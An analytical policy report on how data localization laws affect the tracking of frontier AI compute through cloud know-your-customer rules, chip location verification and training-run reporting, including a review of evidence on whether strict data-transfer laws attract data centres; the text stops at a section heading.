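# Data localization laws and the tracking of frontier AI compute

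## Data localization laws and the three ways of tracking AI compute

A data localization law requires firms to store or process data inside a country, or restricts transfers abroad so much that firms keep the data in the country anyway. Governments adopt such laws for various reasons, often several at once. Tax and banking supervisors want easy access to records. Privacy regulators worry about personal data held under weaker foreign laws. Security services want to read some data themselves and keep rival services from reading it. Economic ministries hope that keeping data in the country will help a domestic industry grow.

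A newer set of policies concerns computing power, or compute. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and frontier compute means both these chips and the work done on them. Chips are physical objects that few companies make and few can afford in large numbers, so they are easier to track than software or ideas. A government can track compute by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, checking where chips are, or requiring developers to report large training runs.

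Different officials wrote these two sets of rules for different purposes, but both apply to data centres. A firm that may not send its data out of a country has a reason to rent or build computers there, and those computers fall under that country's law. Anyone tracking frontier compute then has to deal with more governments, some better placed to help than others. The size of this effect depends on what each law requires.

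### Forms of localization

The mildest rule requires only that a copy of the data stay in the country. Sweden's Accounting Act requires companies to keep their accounting records in Sweden for seven years, and the United Kingdom's Companies Act lets a company store its accounts abroad if it always keeps a copy in the UK. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) compares such rules to the older practice of giving auditors physical access to a firm's books. These rules have almost no effect on where computation happens, since the company can process another copy abroad.

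Under a rule that data be stored only at home, a company may send data abroad for processing but must bring it back afterwards and keep no copies elsewhere. Casalini and López González describe this type of rule in the OECD's *Trade and Cross-Border Data Flows* (2019). It restricts where the company can put the disks that store the data, but not the processors that work on it.

Laws that require data to be processed only at home matter most for AI compute, because they also restrict where the processors can be. Australia's law on electronic health records comes close to this requirement. The body that runs the national record system may hold or process records abroad only if they contain nothing that identifies a patient, so it has to process identified files on machines in Australia. Patients and their doctors may still open a file while they are overseas.

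Few laws define their exceptions as carefully as the Australian one. Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 data localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Only two, both on health records, required domestic storage and set clear conditions for transfer abroad. More than two-thirds required domestic storage and banned transfer. That combination made up 91% of the measures outside the OECD and 35% of those within it. About a third of all measures applied to the whole economy. The rest applied to particular sectors, most often finance and payments, followed by the public sector and telecommunications.

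A transfer restriction, by contrast, lets data leave, but only under conditions such as an approved destination, a standard contract or a regulator's permission. Del Giovane and colleagues leave these rules out of their count because people disagree about which of them keep data at home. That is sensible for a list of laws but too narrow for studying where computers end up, since a condition that a firm cannot meet in practice has the same effect as a ban. The definition of "transfer" can also be broad. Under the measures that China's internet regulator issued in 2022, opening or downloading data from abroad counts as an outbound transfer, so an engineer in Singapore who queries a database in Shanghai may be exporting data even if nobody sends a file.

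Some governments have replaced location requirements with access requirements. From 2006, Denmark required companies to keep their accounting records in the country, with some exceptions. Since 2015, companies may keep them anywhere, as long as the Danish authorities can easily access them. This change is relevant to tracking chips because a regulator with questions about a data centre also needs answers more than it needs to know a location.

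### The scale from 0 to 6

Casalini and López González arranged transfer rules on a seven-step scale, according to what a firm must do before sending personal data abroad. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) placed national laws on this scale to test whether stricter rules lead to more data centres.

| Level | Rule for sending personal data abroad | Examples |
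|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | Afghanistan, Bangladesh |
| 1 | Free transfer; the sender is liable afterwards for misuse abroad | Canada, Hong Kong |
| 2 | The sender judges whether protection abroad is adequate, or relies on consent, a contract or necessity | **India**, Australia, Mexico |
| 3 | A public authority approves destinations; for others the sender needs standard contract terms, approved company rules or consent | Japan, United States |
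| 4 | As level 3, and processing abroad must also follow the sender's home rules | **European Union**, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Free transfer to approved destinations; a regulator's permission for each transfer elsewhere | **Saudi Arabia**, Russia |
| 6 | A regulator's permission for every transfer | **China**, Egypt |

"Adequate" here is a technical term meaning that the other country's law protects personal data about as well as the law at home. At level 2, the exporting firm makes that judgement and bears the risk of being wrong. From level 3 upwards, a public body makes it. The step from level 4 to level 5 probably matters most to a company's lawyers. At level 4, a firm can still send data to an unapproved destination if it does the paperwork and adopts the standard clauses. At level 5, it must ask the regulator for permission, and the regulator may refuse.

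These scores are useful only as a rough guide. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had a language model read the full text of each law and then checked a large sample by hand, and some of the scores are debatable. The United States scores 3, the same as Japan, although it has no general federal privacy statute. China scores 6, the level at which every transfer needs permission. But according to Del Giovane and colleagues' summary, China's 2022 measures require a security assessment only in listed situations, such as transfers of "important data" or transfers by firms that handle the data of at least a million people.

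A larger limitation is that Casalini and López González did not intend the scale to rate whole countries, since one country may let most personal data leave but require health records to stay. Kässi and Lehdonvirta therefore classify only general personal-data laws, which apply across the economy, and leave out rules for single sectors such as health and finance. India's 2 rates only its general law, so it doesn't show how freely all Indian data can move, and an Indian bank may face far stricter rules.

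### Pre-training, fine-tuning and serving

Data laws affect some stages of AI work more than others because the stages use different data. Pre-training is the long run in which a developer first builds a model from a very large body of text, images and code. Much of this material comes from the open web or licensed collections, and the developer can usually gather it wherever the computers are. It will include some personal data about Indians or Germans, and a strict reading of a transfer rule might apply to that data, but it does not include hospital or bank databases that the law ties to one country.

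Fine-tuning customizes a finished model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A hospital that adapts a model to its patient records, or a bank that adapts one to its payment history, is using data that localization laws cover, so the training has to happen where the law allows the records to be. Fine-tuning generally takes far less compute than pre-training.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. Every question a user types can contain personal data, and the questions keep coming for as long as the product is on sale. Cloud companies already let customers choose where inference runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance measures for inference, describes region-by-region access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service, documented data residency on Google's Vertex AI, and a setting that lets Anthropic's customers keep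 processing in the United States. The survey classes this technique as deployable now.

So a localization law most strongly affects where models are served, and has little effect on where they are pre-trained unless something else favors the same location. But a cluster that a cloud company installs in Mumbai or Riyadh to serve local users can also train models, if it is large enough and its chips are well enough connected.

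### What each tracking method tries to establish

**Know-your-customer rules.** A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider to identify its customers, keep records and sometimes report them. The idea comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending it to companies that rent out AI chips, largely because of a gap in US export controls. A Chinese firm that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one, and the US government had no formal way to see this.

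The facts wanted are the customer's identity and the amount of compute the customer uses. The provider has most of this already, because it charges by the chip-hour. Chip-hours convert into the unit in which AI rules count training runs, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is a single calculation such as one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per chip per second × share of the peak achieved

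Suppose a customer rents ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for thirty days at 40% of that peak. Together, the chips perform about 10²⁵ operations. The invoice shows the number of chips and the rental period, and the chip's data sheet lists the peak speed, but the provider has to measure or estimate the percentage of peak at which the chips ran.

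Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably tell training from serving, and count the compute, from the billing and technical data they have. But providers cannot see what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's own code and data. A customer who splits a run among several providers will also look small to each of them unless the providers compare records. Some leading developers own their data centres, so provider and customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply to these companies too, but the check is weak because each company would be identifying itself.

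A government has to compel the operator, meaning the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it. The operator may not own the building, and the owner may know nothing about the customers.

**Chip location verification** is any method of checking that an AI chip is at the location given by its owner or in its export licence. Whoever has the chip in their building knows where it is. The manufacturer knows where it shipped the chip, but that may be of little use after one or two resales. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews the options, from tracing shipping papers and sending inspectors to demanding the return of a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

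The most novel option for locating chips measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply received four milliseconds after the challenge was sent puts the chip within about 400 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, since congestion or an indirect route could explain it. Using several servers gives a better estimate, but near a border even a good estimate may be too coarse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using satellite signals in such cases, which would probably require the chips' owners or users to install antennas.

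Avellar and Grunewald rightly separate the location of a chip from who uses it and what for, since a customer on another continent can use a chip that has never left its licensed data centre. The government can impose conditions on the exporter in the export licence, and can reach the buyer through the exporter. But the buyer controls what an inspector sees. In a 2026 case against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, American prosecutors allege a scheme that put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China.

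**Training-run reporting** requires developers to tell a government about a training run or model above a set size. The developer has to supply this information because nobody else can say with confidence whether a month of heavy chip use went into one large model or twenty small ones. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes two early versions. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report plans for training runs at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The paper gives the unit as operations per second, which would be a speed, but both thresholds count total operations over the whole run.

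The reliability of a report of this kind depends on the developer's honesty unless someone can check it. Heim and colleagues would have the cloud provider do this. If a developer says it trained several small models, the provider can check whether the usage records are consistent with that claim.

Both this method and KYC for frontier developers are based on training, and Egan and Heim expressly exclude large-scale serving from their scheme. Localization laws mostly affect serving, so a data centre that exists because of one may run for years on work that meets neither kind of threshold. A location check would cover its chips from the day they arrive, whatever they are used for.

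### Four legal hooks

Knowing who holds a fact helps a government only if it has authority over that person. A legal hook is the basis on which a government claims that authority, and four legal hooks matter for compute.

The most familiar way to track compute is through territory, since a state may regulate what happens on its soil, whoever does it. The EU, for example, requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance. Localization laws directly strengthen this kind of tracking, because each data centre that a firm builds in a country to comply with such a law is one more that the country's government can inspect.

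A state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad, which can give it authority over data centres they operate in other countries. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a US cloud company must produce data it controls in answer to a valid American order, even when the server is in another country. To measure how far this authority extends, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They found that American companies operate 18% of the projects, but 48% by value of investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the share by value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the researchers used announced investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Even so, it is clear enough that many governments that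 have brought data centres within their borders share authority over them with the US government.

The chip's origin gives a third basis for jurisdiction. American export rules still apply to a controlled chip after a foreign company buys and resells it. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". They add that tracing the goods may be impractical without the foreign government's help, because the company records and buildings are in its territory.

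Finally, a government can set conditions for anyone who sells in its market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a foreign firm that offers goods or services to people in the EU, though having a website that they can open is not enough. The AI Act likewise applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. Conditions of this kind apply wherever the servers are, but they don't cover a developer who stays out of the market.

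The hooks overlap. Imagine a data centre in Saudi Arabia that an American company runs on American-designed chips, where a developer trains a model for sale in Europe. Saudi Arabia has the territory, the United States has both the operator and the chips, and the EU has the market. Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim of this sort is a long way from control, which depends on a government's power to enforce, on the company's cooperation and on agreements between states. The tracking methods differ in which claim they mainly need:

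| Tracking method | Fact to establish | Who has to supply it | Main legal hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC rule | Who uses the compute, and how much | The operator | Operator's nationality, or territory where the operator is foreign |
| Chip location verification | Where the chip is | The exporter and the chip's owner | Chip's origin |
| Training-run reporting | Whether a run or model exceeds a set size | The developer | Sale of the model in the market, or territory where the developer works at home |

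## Three views of what localization does to oversight

A data centre's location affects which government can enter the building, which companies are likely to run it and which laws cover its records. Few writers have asked directly whether localization laws, which influence that location, make frontier compute harder or easier to track. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, comes closest, with a discussion of how oversight of cloud companies would work across borders. Most other writers addressed related topics such as trade, sovereignty or the geography of cloud computing, so the three views below go further than what most of their supporters have published.

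### Localization hinders oversight

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Localization laws lead firms to put AI chips in more countries, and sometimes to use local operators instead of the large American cloud companies.
2. Overseeing those chips then takes the agreement of more governments and honest records from more companies.
3. With more sites and more owners, smugglers have more places from which to divert chips, and a customer can more easily split a training run among operators.
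4. Transfer restrictions may keep the operators' records in the country. So may blocking provisions, which forbid handing data to a foreign authority without local approval or a treaty.
5. A government trying to follow frontier compute therefore sees less of it than if firms served the world from a few large sites.

Heim and colleagues argue for parts of this directly. A cloud company with data centres in many countries can face conflicting duties to its own government and the host government. The United States passed the CLOUD Act after its investigators had trouble getting data that American companies stored abroad. Heim and colleagues expect more friction over AI, because a frontier model is valuable and a government might misuse the access an oversight scheme gave it. They point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese citizens and companies to help the intelligence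 services, and to American surveillance orders that gave the US government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

Transferring records across borders causes legal problems even between allies. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if the US government makes American cloud companies report on European customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build oversight into chips, also lists EU–US transfer law among the legal complications. The problem is probably smaller for frontier developers than for cloud customers in general, because the GDPR protects the personal data of people such as a developer's directors, but not company data such as chip-hours. Other laws, such as those on state secrets, could still cover chip-hours.

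How worrying split training runs are depends heavily on who operates the new sites. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, but detecting one spread over several providers is much harder. They are somewhat reassured by the number of providers a developer would need. If a reporting threshold were just above the compute used for today's models, and the next model needed ten times as much, keeping every share below the threshold would take more than ten providers, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. Localization would weaken this reassurance if it created many new large operators. If Amazon opens ten more cloud regions, it can still add up a customer's use across all of them, but ten new national cloud companies would have to share records to do the same.

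The point about diversion is an inference from work on export controls. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* compares selling chips abroad with renting out access to them. A rental provider can change or stop a customer's access at any time, while the paper finds no way to influence how a buyer uses an exported chip. American export law still applies to that chip, but enforcing it abroad is slower than closing a cloud account. If a localization law leads a country to buy chips it would otherwise have rented from abroad, the exporting government loses that quicker form of control, though it loses much less if an American company runs the local data centre.

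The US government has a different criticism of localization, which concerns markets and criminal evidence. In a memo dated 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, according to a Reuters report summarized in EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). The memo named France's SecNumCloud certification for cloud services, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and debates in Malaysia. Rubio complained that governments were using worries about American access to justify policies that could disadvantage American companies, for instance in public contracts. This criticism applies to frontier compute only if the US government also wants to use its power over American cloud companies to find out who is training large models.

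Heim and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the conflict over records. A cloud company could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could share some of the information with the US government. Localization would then do less harm to oversight, because the full customer file could stay where it is. But this requires allies who want to take part, and Heim and colleagues worry that countries building their own compute, such as India, Japan and the United Kingdom, may lose interest in common rules.

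### Localization helps oversight

A more optimistic argument starts from the powers of the host government:

1. A state can enforce its rules most reliably on its own territory.
2. Localized compute is in buildings that the local authorities know about and have licensed, and that inspectors can enter, with the police if necessary.
3. To prove that data stayed in the country, an operator has to document where it processes the data. Someone tracking compute wants much the same information.
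4. Governments that host compute can therefore each inspect their own share, and together they can check more than any of them could from abroad.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) supports the first premise. It describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind and one that every state has, whereas other states may contest a law that reaches servers abroad. The paper suggests that a country with suitable chips could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts in a local cloud region. It also mentions a modest scheme in Norway, where data centre operators must already register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

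They examined which countries could govern AI through compute, and did not argue that data localization laws would put more countries in that position. Kässi and Lehdonvirta come closer to that argument. In the April 2026 version of their paper, which lowers India's score to 1 and the United States' to 0 on the scale from 0 to 6, they conclude that governments can use transfer laws to limit how far data-intensive activities fall under foreign territorial jurisdiction. This gives the host government more control but may leave less to a foreign government trying to track the same chips, so the optimists and the pessimists are partly talking about oversight by different governments.

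Advocates of digital sovereignty, the idea that a state should control its own digital infrastructure, are mostly concerned with the host government. Richardson and colleagues cite India's Data Center Policy, which calls for hosting data centres domestically to protect national interests, and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, which treats domestic data centres and clouds as essential to European sovereignty. France's SecNumCloud adds legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. Some governments also fear that the US government could switch off American technology they depend on. Talk of this "kill switch" was widespread enough by July 2026 that Rubio told diplomats to play it down (Reuters, *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech 'kill switch'*, 2026).

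None of these policies exists to track frontier AI, and some would get in the way of an international scheme. A sovereign cloud is designed to keep data, and often the operator, out of reach of foreign law, which would hinder American requests for information about a training run as well as requests for emails. The optimistic conclusion therefore holds only if the host government inspects its data centres and shares what it finds, which sovereignty policies don't ensure.

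Even a willing host government has less power where a foreign company runs the data centre. Its inspectors can enter the building, but the usage records and the staff who understand them may be in another country.

The premise about data residency has better support, at least for serving. In its full form, the region-restricted inference that *Beyond Training* surveys includes documented statements about where data stays, network barriers around the region, and audit logs kept in the same jurisdiction. An operator with all three could answer many of a regulator's questions about where a model ran. But the vendor's statement covers a customer's workload, not the serial numbers of the chips, so a chip inspector would have to connect the two. And because the logs stay in the country, a foreign authority might be unable to obtain the best evidence of where the processing took place. Region-restricted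 inference therefore supports both the optimistic and the pessimistic view, depending on who wants to see the logs.

### Localization matters little

Both arguments so far assume that data laws have a real influence on where frontier compute is. Someone who doubts this can argue:

1. Developers train frontier models where they can get enough electricity, capital and licensed chips.
2. Data laws supply none of these, and most pre-training data can travel to wherever they are available.
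3. Localization laws therefore mainly move storage and the serving of models.
4. Since KYC proposals and reporting duties for frontier AI are mostly about training, the people enforcing them face roughly the same task with or without localization.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also provide evidence for this view. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. Customers could rent the chips in 30 of those countries and territories, but only 17 had the A100 or the newer H100, the chips best suited to training. The other 13 had only the V100, a 2017 chip that was still adequate for serving. The H100 was available only in the United States and the Netherlands.

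The researchers also interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy and research. Some attributed the pattern to the different needs of training and serving models. A voice assistant works badly if its server is too far away, so providers spread serving capacity around the world. Training can happen on another continent with little loss, so providers have less reason to build a large training cluster in every region. However, one interviewee said some European organizations needed to train models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, on data that could not leave Europe, and expected the cloud companies to respond. That would be an exception to the second premise.

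This census is good evidence about 2023 but weaker evidence about the present. It counted regions, not chips, and it left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips, which are used for much of frontier training. Export controls also explain part of the pattern, since American rules kept the H100 out of China.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which access to chips seems to have mattered more than data law. China's transfer rules are among the strictest in the world, yet Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. These rentals are public and legal. They show that a strict law doesn't necessarily keep training at home when the chips are elsewhere. They also partly support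 the pessimists, because a government that wants to know what these companies are training must get that information from operators in several countries.

Critics of Europe's sovereignty policies make a related argument. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) recommends faster permits for data centres, more grid capacity and deeper capital markets, and opposes excluding cloud companies because of their nationality. The think tank wanted to show how Europe could get more compute and didn't consider whether anyone could track it. But if slow permits and too little electricity and money are holding back European data centres, a stricter data law will not bring frontier training to Europe.

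Richardson and colleagues' data on projects outside the United States fit this reasoning reasonably well. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country, or shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. Every AI project whose processors they could identify used American-designed ones, so American chip licences could affect nearly all of them. American tax policy could also influence where data centres are built. President Trump has vowed to tax American companies that build them abroad, though without explaining how, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech* (2026).

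The last premise is the weakest. It holds for the rules governments have written or proposed so far, but localization would matter a good deal to a government that wanted to track the serving of frontier models, or to know where every advanced chip is, whatever it is used for.

### Which rules need international cooperation

If localization divides oversight among more governments, the harm depends on how much those governments would have gained by acting together. Dennis, Clare and colleagues estimated this gain for nine areas of AI policy in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2024).

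Dennis and colleagues judged each area by four reasons for governments to cooperate. One country's AI systems may harm people in another. Firms may relocate to avoid strict rules. Some governments have much less capacity to regulate than others. And incompatible national standards may divide markets or make safety measures less effective. On these criteria, the researchers found strong benefits from internationalizing oversight of compute providers, along with model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (ways to show where content came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and chip distribution.

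This supports the pessimists' premise that having each country oversee cloud companies separately has serious drawbacks. Egan and Heim had already recommended working with international partners on their KYC scheme. The result for chip distribution is less favorable to the pessimists, because it suggests that countries have less to gain from cooperating on where chips go than on who uses them.

The comparison suggests how a conflict could arise, though it doesn't show that localization laws cause fragmentation. In its summary of the findings, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes national rules as one option for the areas with lower or mixed benefits. That seems reasonable for data privacy alone, but a cloud company's customer file can fall under both privacy law and compute oversight. If each country writes its own privacy rules without considering compute, some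 may forbid the exchange of records that an international scheme for cloud companies would need.

Cooperation also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions slow negotiations, limits on national sovereignty and less room for countries to experiment. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. This would give reluctant governments a strong reason to join, but it could hurt the American chip industry. It would also stop working if the United States and its partners lost their lead in chips.

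### Points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and someone could side with the optimists on one and the pessimists on another.

Both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments assume that localization laws bring substantial compute to more countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta find this effect in some countries but not in most. Where no data centres move, a law can still restrict access to the records of data centres already there.

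A localization law might bring a country many data centres that only store data and serve models. Whether frontier training also moves there depends on whether developers need the restricted data badly enough to train where it is, and whether clusters built for serving are large enough to take on training later.

**Who can compel the operator?** If the operator is a local company, only the host government can directly compel it. This helps oversight if that government is willing and competent, and harms it otherwise. A foreign operator may be unable to obey both the host government and its home government.

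**May records and chip signals cross borders?** A customer file contains some personal data, and perhaps commercial or state secrets. A chip's reply to a timing server contains much less, but a government that regards its data centres as strategic may still object to a foreign server locating the chips inside them. An agreement to share only summaries would solve part of the problem, if the government receiving them trusts whoever prepares them.

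Heim and colleagues deliberately focus more on the companies that own and operate data centres than on where the buildings are. When a reporting duty depends on where the developer sells the model, as under the EU's AI Act, moving a training run abroad doesn't remove the duty, though it may change who can check whether the report is true.

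## Do localization laws move data centres?

If strict data laws bring data centres into a country, more should open there after its laws tighten than in comparable countries whose laws did not change. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested this across most of the world in a January 2026 draft, heavily revised in April. They found no clear effect across all countries in either version. In both, openings rose in larger or more consumer-oriented economies, though some of the evidence for this is shaky.

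### Comparing countries before and after a strict law

The January draft covers 195 countries from 2010 to 2024. It counts new data-centre sites in each country each year, using a commercial property database that S&P Global compiles from company reports, regulatory filings and similar documents. The count is zero in 73% of country-years, and the highest is 189.

The study counts a country as treated from the first year its general privacy law is at least as strict as the GDPR (level 4 or above on the 0-to-6 scale). The scores exclude sector-specific rules, so the study tests broad transfer restrictions, not outright requirements that banks or hospitals keep their data in the country. India is below level 4 in both versions, so it counts as untreated.

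A standard regression would compare the change in each country with the change elsewhere in the same years. This can give the wrong answer when countries adopt laws at different times and the effects build up slowly. Suppose one country tightens its law in 2015 and another in 2018. The regression partly uses the first country as a benchmark for the second, but the first may still be adding data centres because of its own law. If so, the second country's law will look less effective than it was.

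To avoid this, the study uses a method from Sun and Abraham's *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018). It groups countries by the year they tightened their laws, compares each group only with countries that have not yet done so, and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight. The comparison still assumes that openings in the two sets of countries would have followed parallel paths without the laws. Nobody can check this directly, but the paths were roughly parallel in the years before each tightening, which is some reassurance.

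### More openings in some countries

The table shows the estimated change in new sites per country per year, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Group of countries | January 2026 (195 countries) | April 2026 (158 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.834 (1.247) | 0.680 (0.965) |
| Higher GDP | **1.195 (0.339)** | 1.045 (0.578) |
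| Lower GDP | −0.164 (0.170) | 0.005 (0.044) |
| Industry closer to consumers | **0.608 (0.239)** | **1.325 (0.664)** |
| Industry further from consumers | 0.583 (2.060) | 0.075 (0.292) |
| Larger population | 1.286 (0.698) | 1.123 (1.494) |
| Smaller population | 0.104 (0.112) | 0.143 (0.159) |

*Bold marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.*

The January estimate for all countries is compatible with anything from about 1.6 fewer sites a year to 3.3 more. The result is much firmer for "richer" countries, meaning those with a larger total GDP, not a higher GDP per head. They opened about 1.2 more sites a year, 40% above their average before the laws.

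Kässi and Lehdonvirta also divided countries by how close their industries are to the final consumer, assuming that a retailer handles more personal data than a steelmaker. Countries with more consumer-facing industry opened 0.608 more sites a year, a rise of about 60%. But the January draft's estimate for the remaining countries was almost the same, at 0.583, though far less precise. That draft therefore gave little reason to think that consumer-facing industry explained the rise.

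The evidence for it is stronger in the April version. The estimate is now 1.325 for consumer-facing economies, an increase of a third over their pre-law average, and close to zero for the others. The GDP result, however, has weakened and is significant only at the 10% level. The sample and the classification of laws both changed between versions, and the consumer-facing group seems to have changed a lot too. Its treated countries averaged one new site a year before their laws in the January data and four in the April data. The result changed so much in three months that its exact size doesn't deserve much trust. In both versions, smaller economies show almost no response.

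Testing six groups also raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for this in April, the consumer-facing and GDP results were no longer significant. Both became strongly significant again once they capped each country's most extreme years. They conclude that the extreme years mostly add noise. That is reasonable for ordinary data centres, but someone tracking AI compute may care most about the years in which a country opens many sites at once.

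The researchers also estimate that, without the tighter laws, treated countries would have had about 15% fewer sites by 2024, and consumer-facing ones 22% fewer. The 15% figure is little more than an illustration, because it comes from the estimate for all countries, which could easily be zero.

### Other possible causes

Governments often pass privacy laws alongside tax breaks, new cables and other support for the digital economy, which could attract data centres on their own. Cryptocurrency mining sites provide a comparison because they need power, cooling and buildings, as other data centres do, but process no personal data, so a transfer law should not affect them. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that the number of mining sites did not change after countries tightened their laws. This is evidence against a general boom in data centres as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against policies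 aimed specifically at cloud companies, such as promises of government contracts, because those would not attract miners either.

As another check, the April version varies the level at which a law counts as strict. In the groups that respond, the estimated effect is smaller when the threshold is level 3 and larger when it is level 5. One would expect this if the law itself were responsible, although few countries have reached level 5.

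Francesco Venturini, an economist at the University of Urbino who discussed Kässi and Lehdonvirta's draft at a workshop in Rome in February 2026, asked whether the causation might run the other way. So few data centres open in a typical country that a handful of companies could be behind them, and those companies might influence the law. He also doubted that a standard regression suited data with so many zeros. In the April version, Kässi and Lehdonvirta add a model designed for counts, which gives similar results. They only partly rule out reverse causation. Openings did not rise gradually before the laws, but they accept that a government might tighten its rules because it expects a particular large investment.

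A law could also draw data centres away from the countries used for comparison, which would lower their numbers and make the estimate too high. To check for this, the researchers added up openings in the other countries of the same region and found no change around the date of each tightening. This test cannot detect a shift from a distant hub, such as the United States, to the country with the new law.

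Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue in the April version that long-distance shifts are unlikely because of delay. Data typically takes more than 80 to 100 milliseconds to travel between continents, compared with less than 20 within a region. This argument is good for video calls and chatbots but poor for training, where delay matters little. Contrary to what they write, their test would also miss investment that moved from Germany to Ireland or Finland, because the United Nations regions they used put Germany in Western Europe and the other two in Northern Europe. This gap matters because the GDPR lets data move freely within the EU, so a German firm can comply by using a data centre in Ireland.

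### The law as a quota

To explain how a law that makes computing more expensive could still attract data centres, Kässi and Lehdonvirta built a model in which the law works as a quota. A firm can build computing capacity at home at a price *p*ₗ per unit, plus a fixed cost, or rent it abroad at a price *p*ᵣ. The law requires at least a share ω of the firm's computing to happen at home. If home is cheaper, the firm is there already and the law changes nothing. If abroad is cheaper, the firm does the required minimum at home and pays an average price of

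*p* = *p*ᵣ + (*p*ₗ − *p*ᵣ) × ω

A stricter law raises ω, and so raises the average price. The firm responds by using less computing in total:

total compute = (*K* / *p*)^(1/(1−α))

Here *K* is a demand constant that is larger in bigger markets and where data is worth more. The exponent depends on α, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly extra computing stops being useful. The closer α is to 1, the more a firm cuts back when the price rises. Local compute is ω times the total, so a stricter law raises the home country's share but reduces the total.

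Suppose α is 0.5, the foreign price and *K* are both 1, and the law raises the required local share from 20% to 40%.

| Local price | Required local share | Average price | Total compute | Local compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 1.04 | 0.925 | 0.185 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 1.08 | 0.857 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.80 | 0.309 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.60 | 0.148 | 0.059 |

When local computing costs 20% more than foreign computing, total compute falls by about 7% and local compute rises by about 85%. When it costs five times as much, total compute falls by more than half and local compute also falls slightly. In the second case, local compute peaks when the required share is 25% and falls if the requirement is tightened further.

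With these numbers, the move from 20% to 40% backfires only if local computing costs at least about four and a half times as much as foreign computing. Few countries are likely to have a gap that large. But this threshold depends heavily on α. If α is 0.8, it falls to about 1.9 times, which is easier to imagine in a small country with expensive electricity. Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not estimate α or ω from data, so the model shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

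They also built the model to fit results they already had, so its agreement with those results is not a separate test. They tested one further prediction, that a stricter law should attract more data centres where local computing is cheap. Openings did rise more in countries that generate a lot of electricity, but those are mostly the same countries that have a high GDP, so this adds little evidence.

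The fixed cost helps explain why small economies show no response. A firm with few customers in a country may be unable to justify building there. Even where demand is sufficient, Richardson and colleagues advise governments to consider how often local data centre projects have stalled.

### Why European firms computed less after the GDPR

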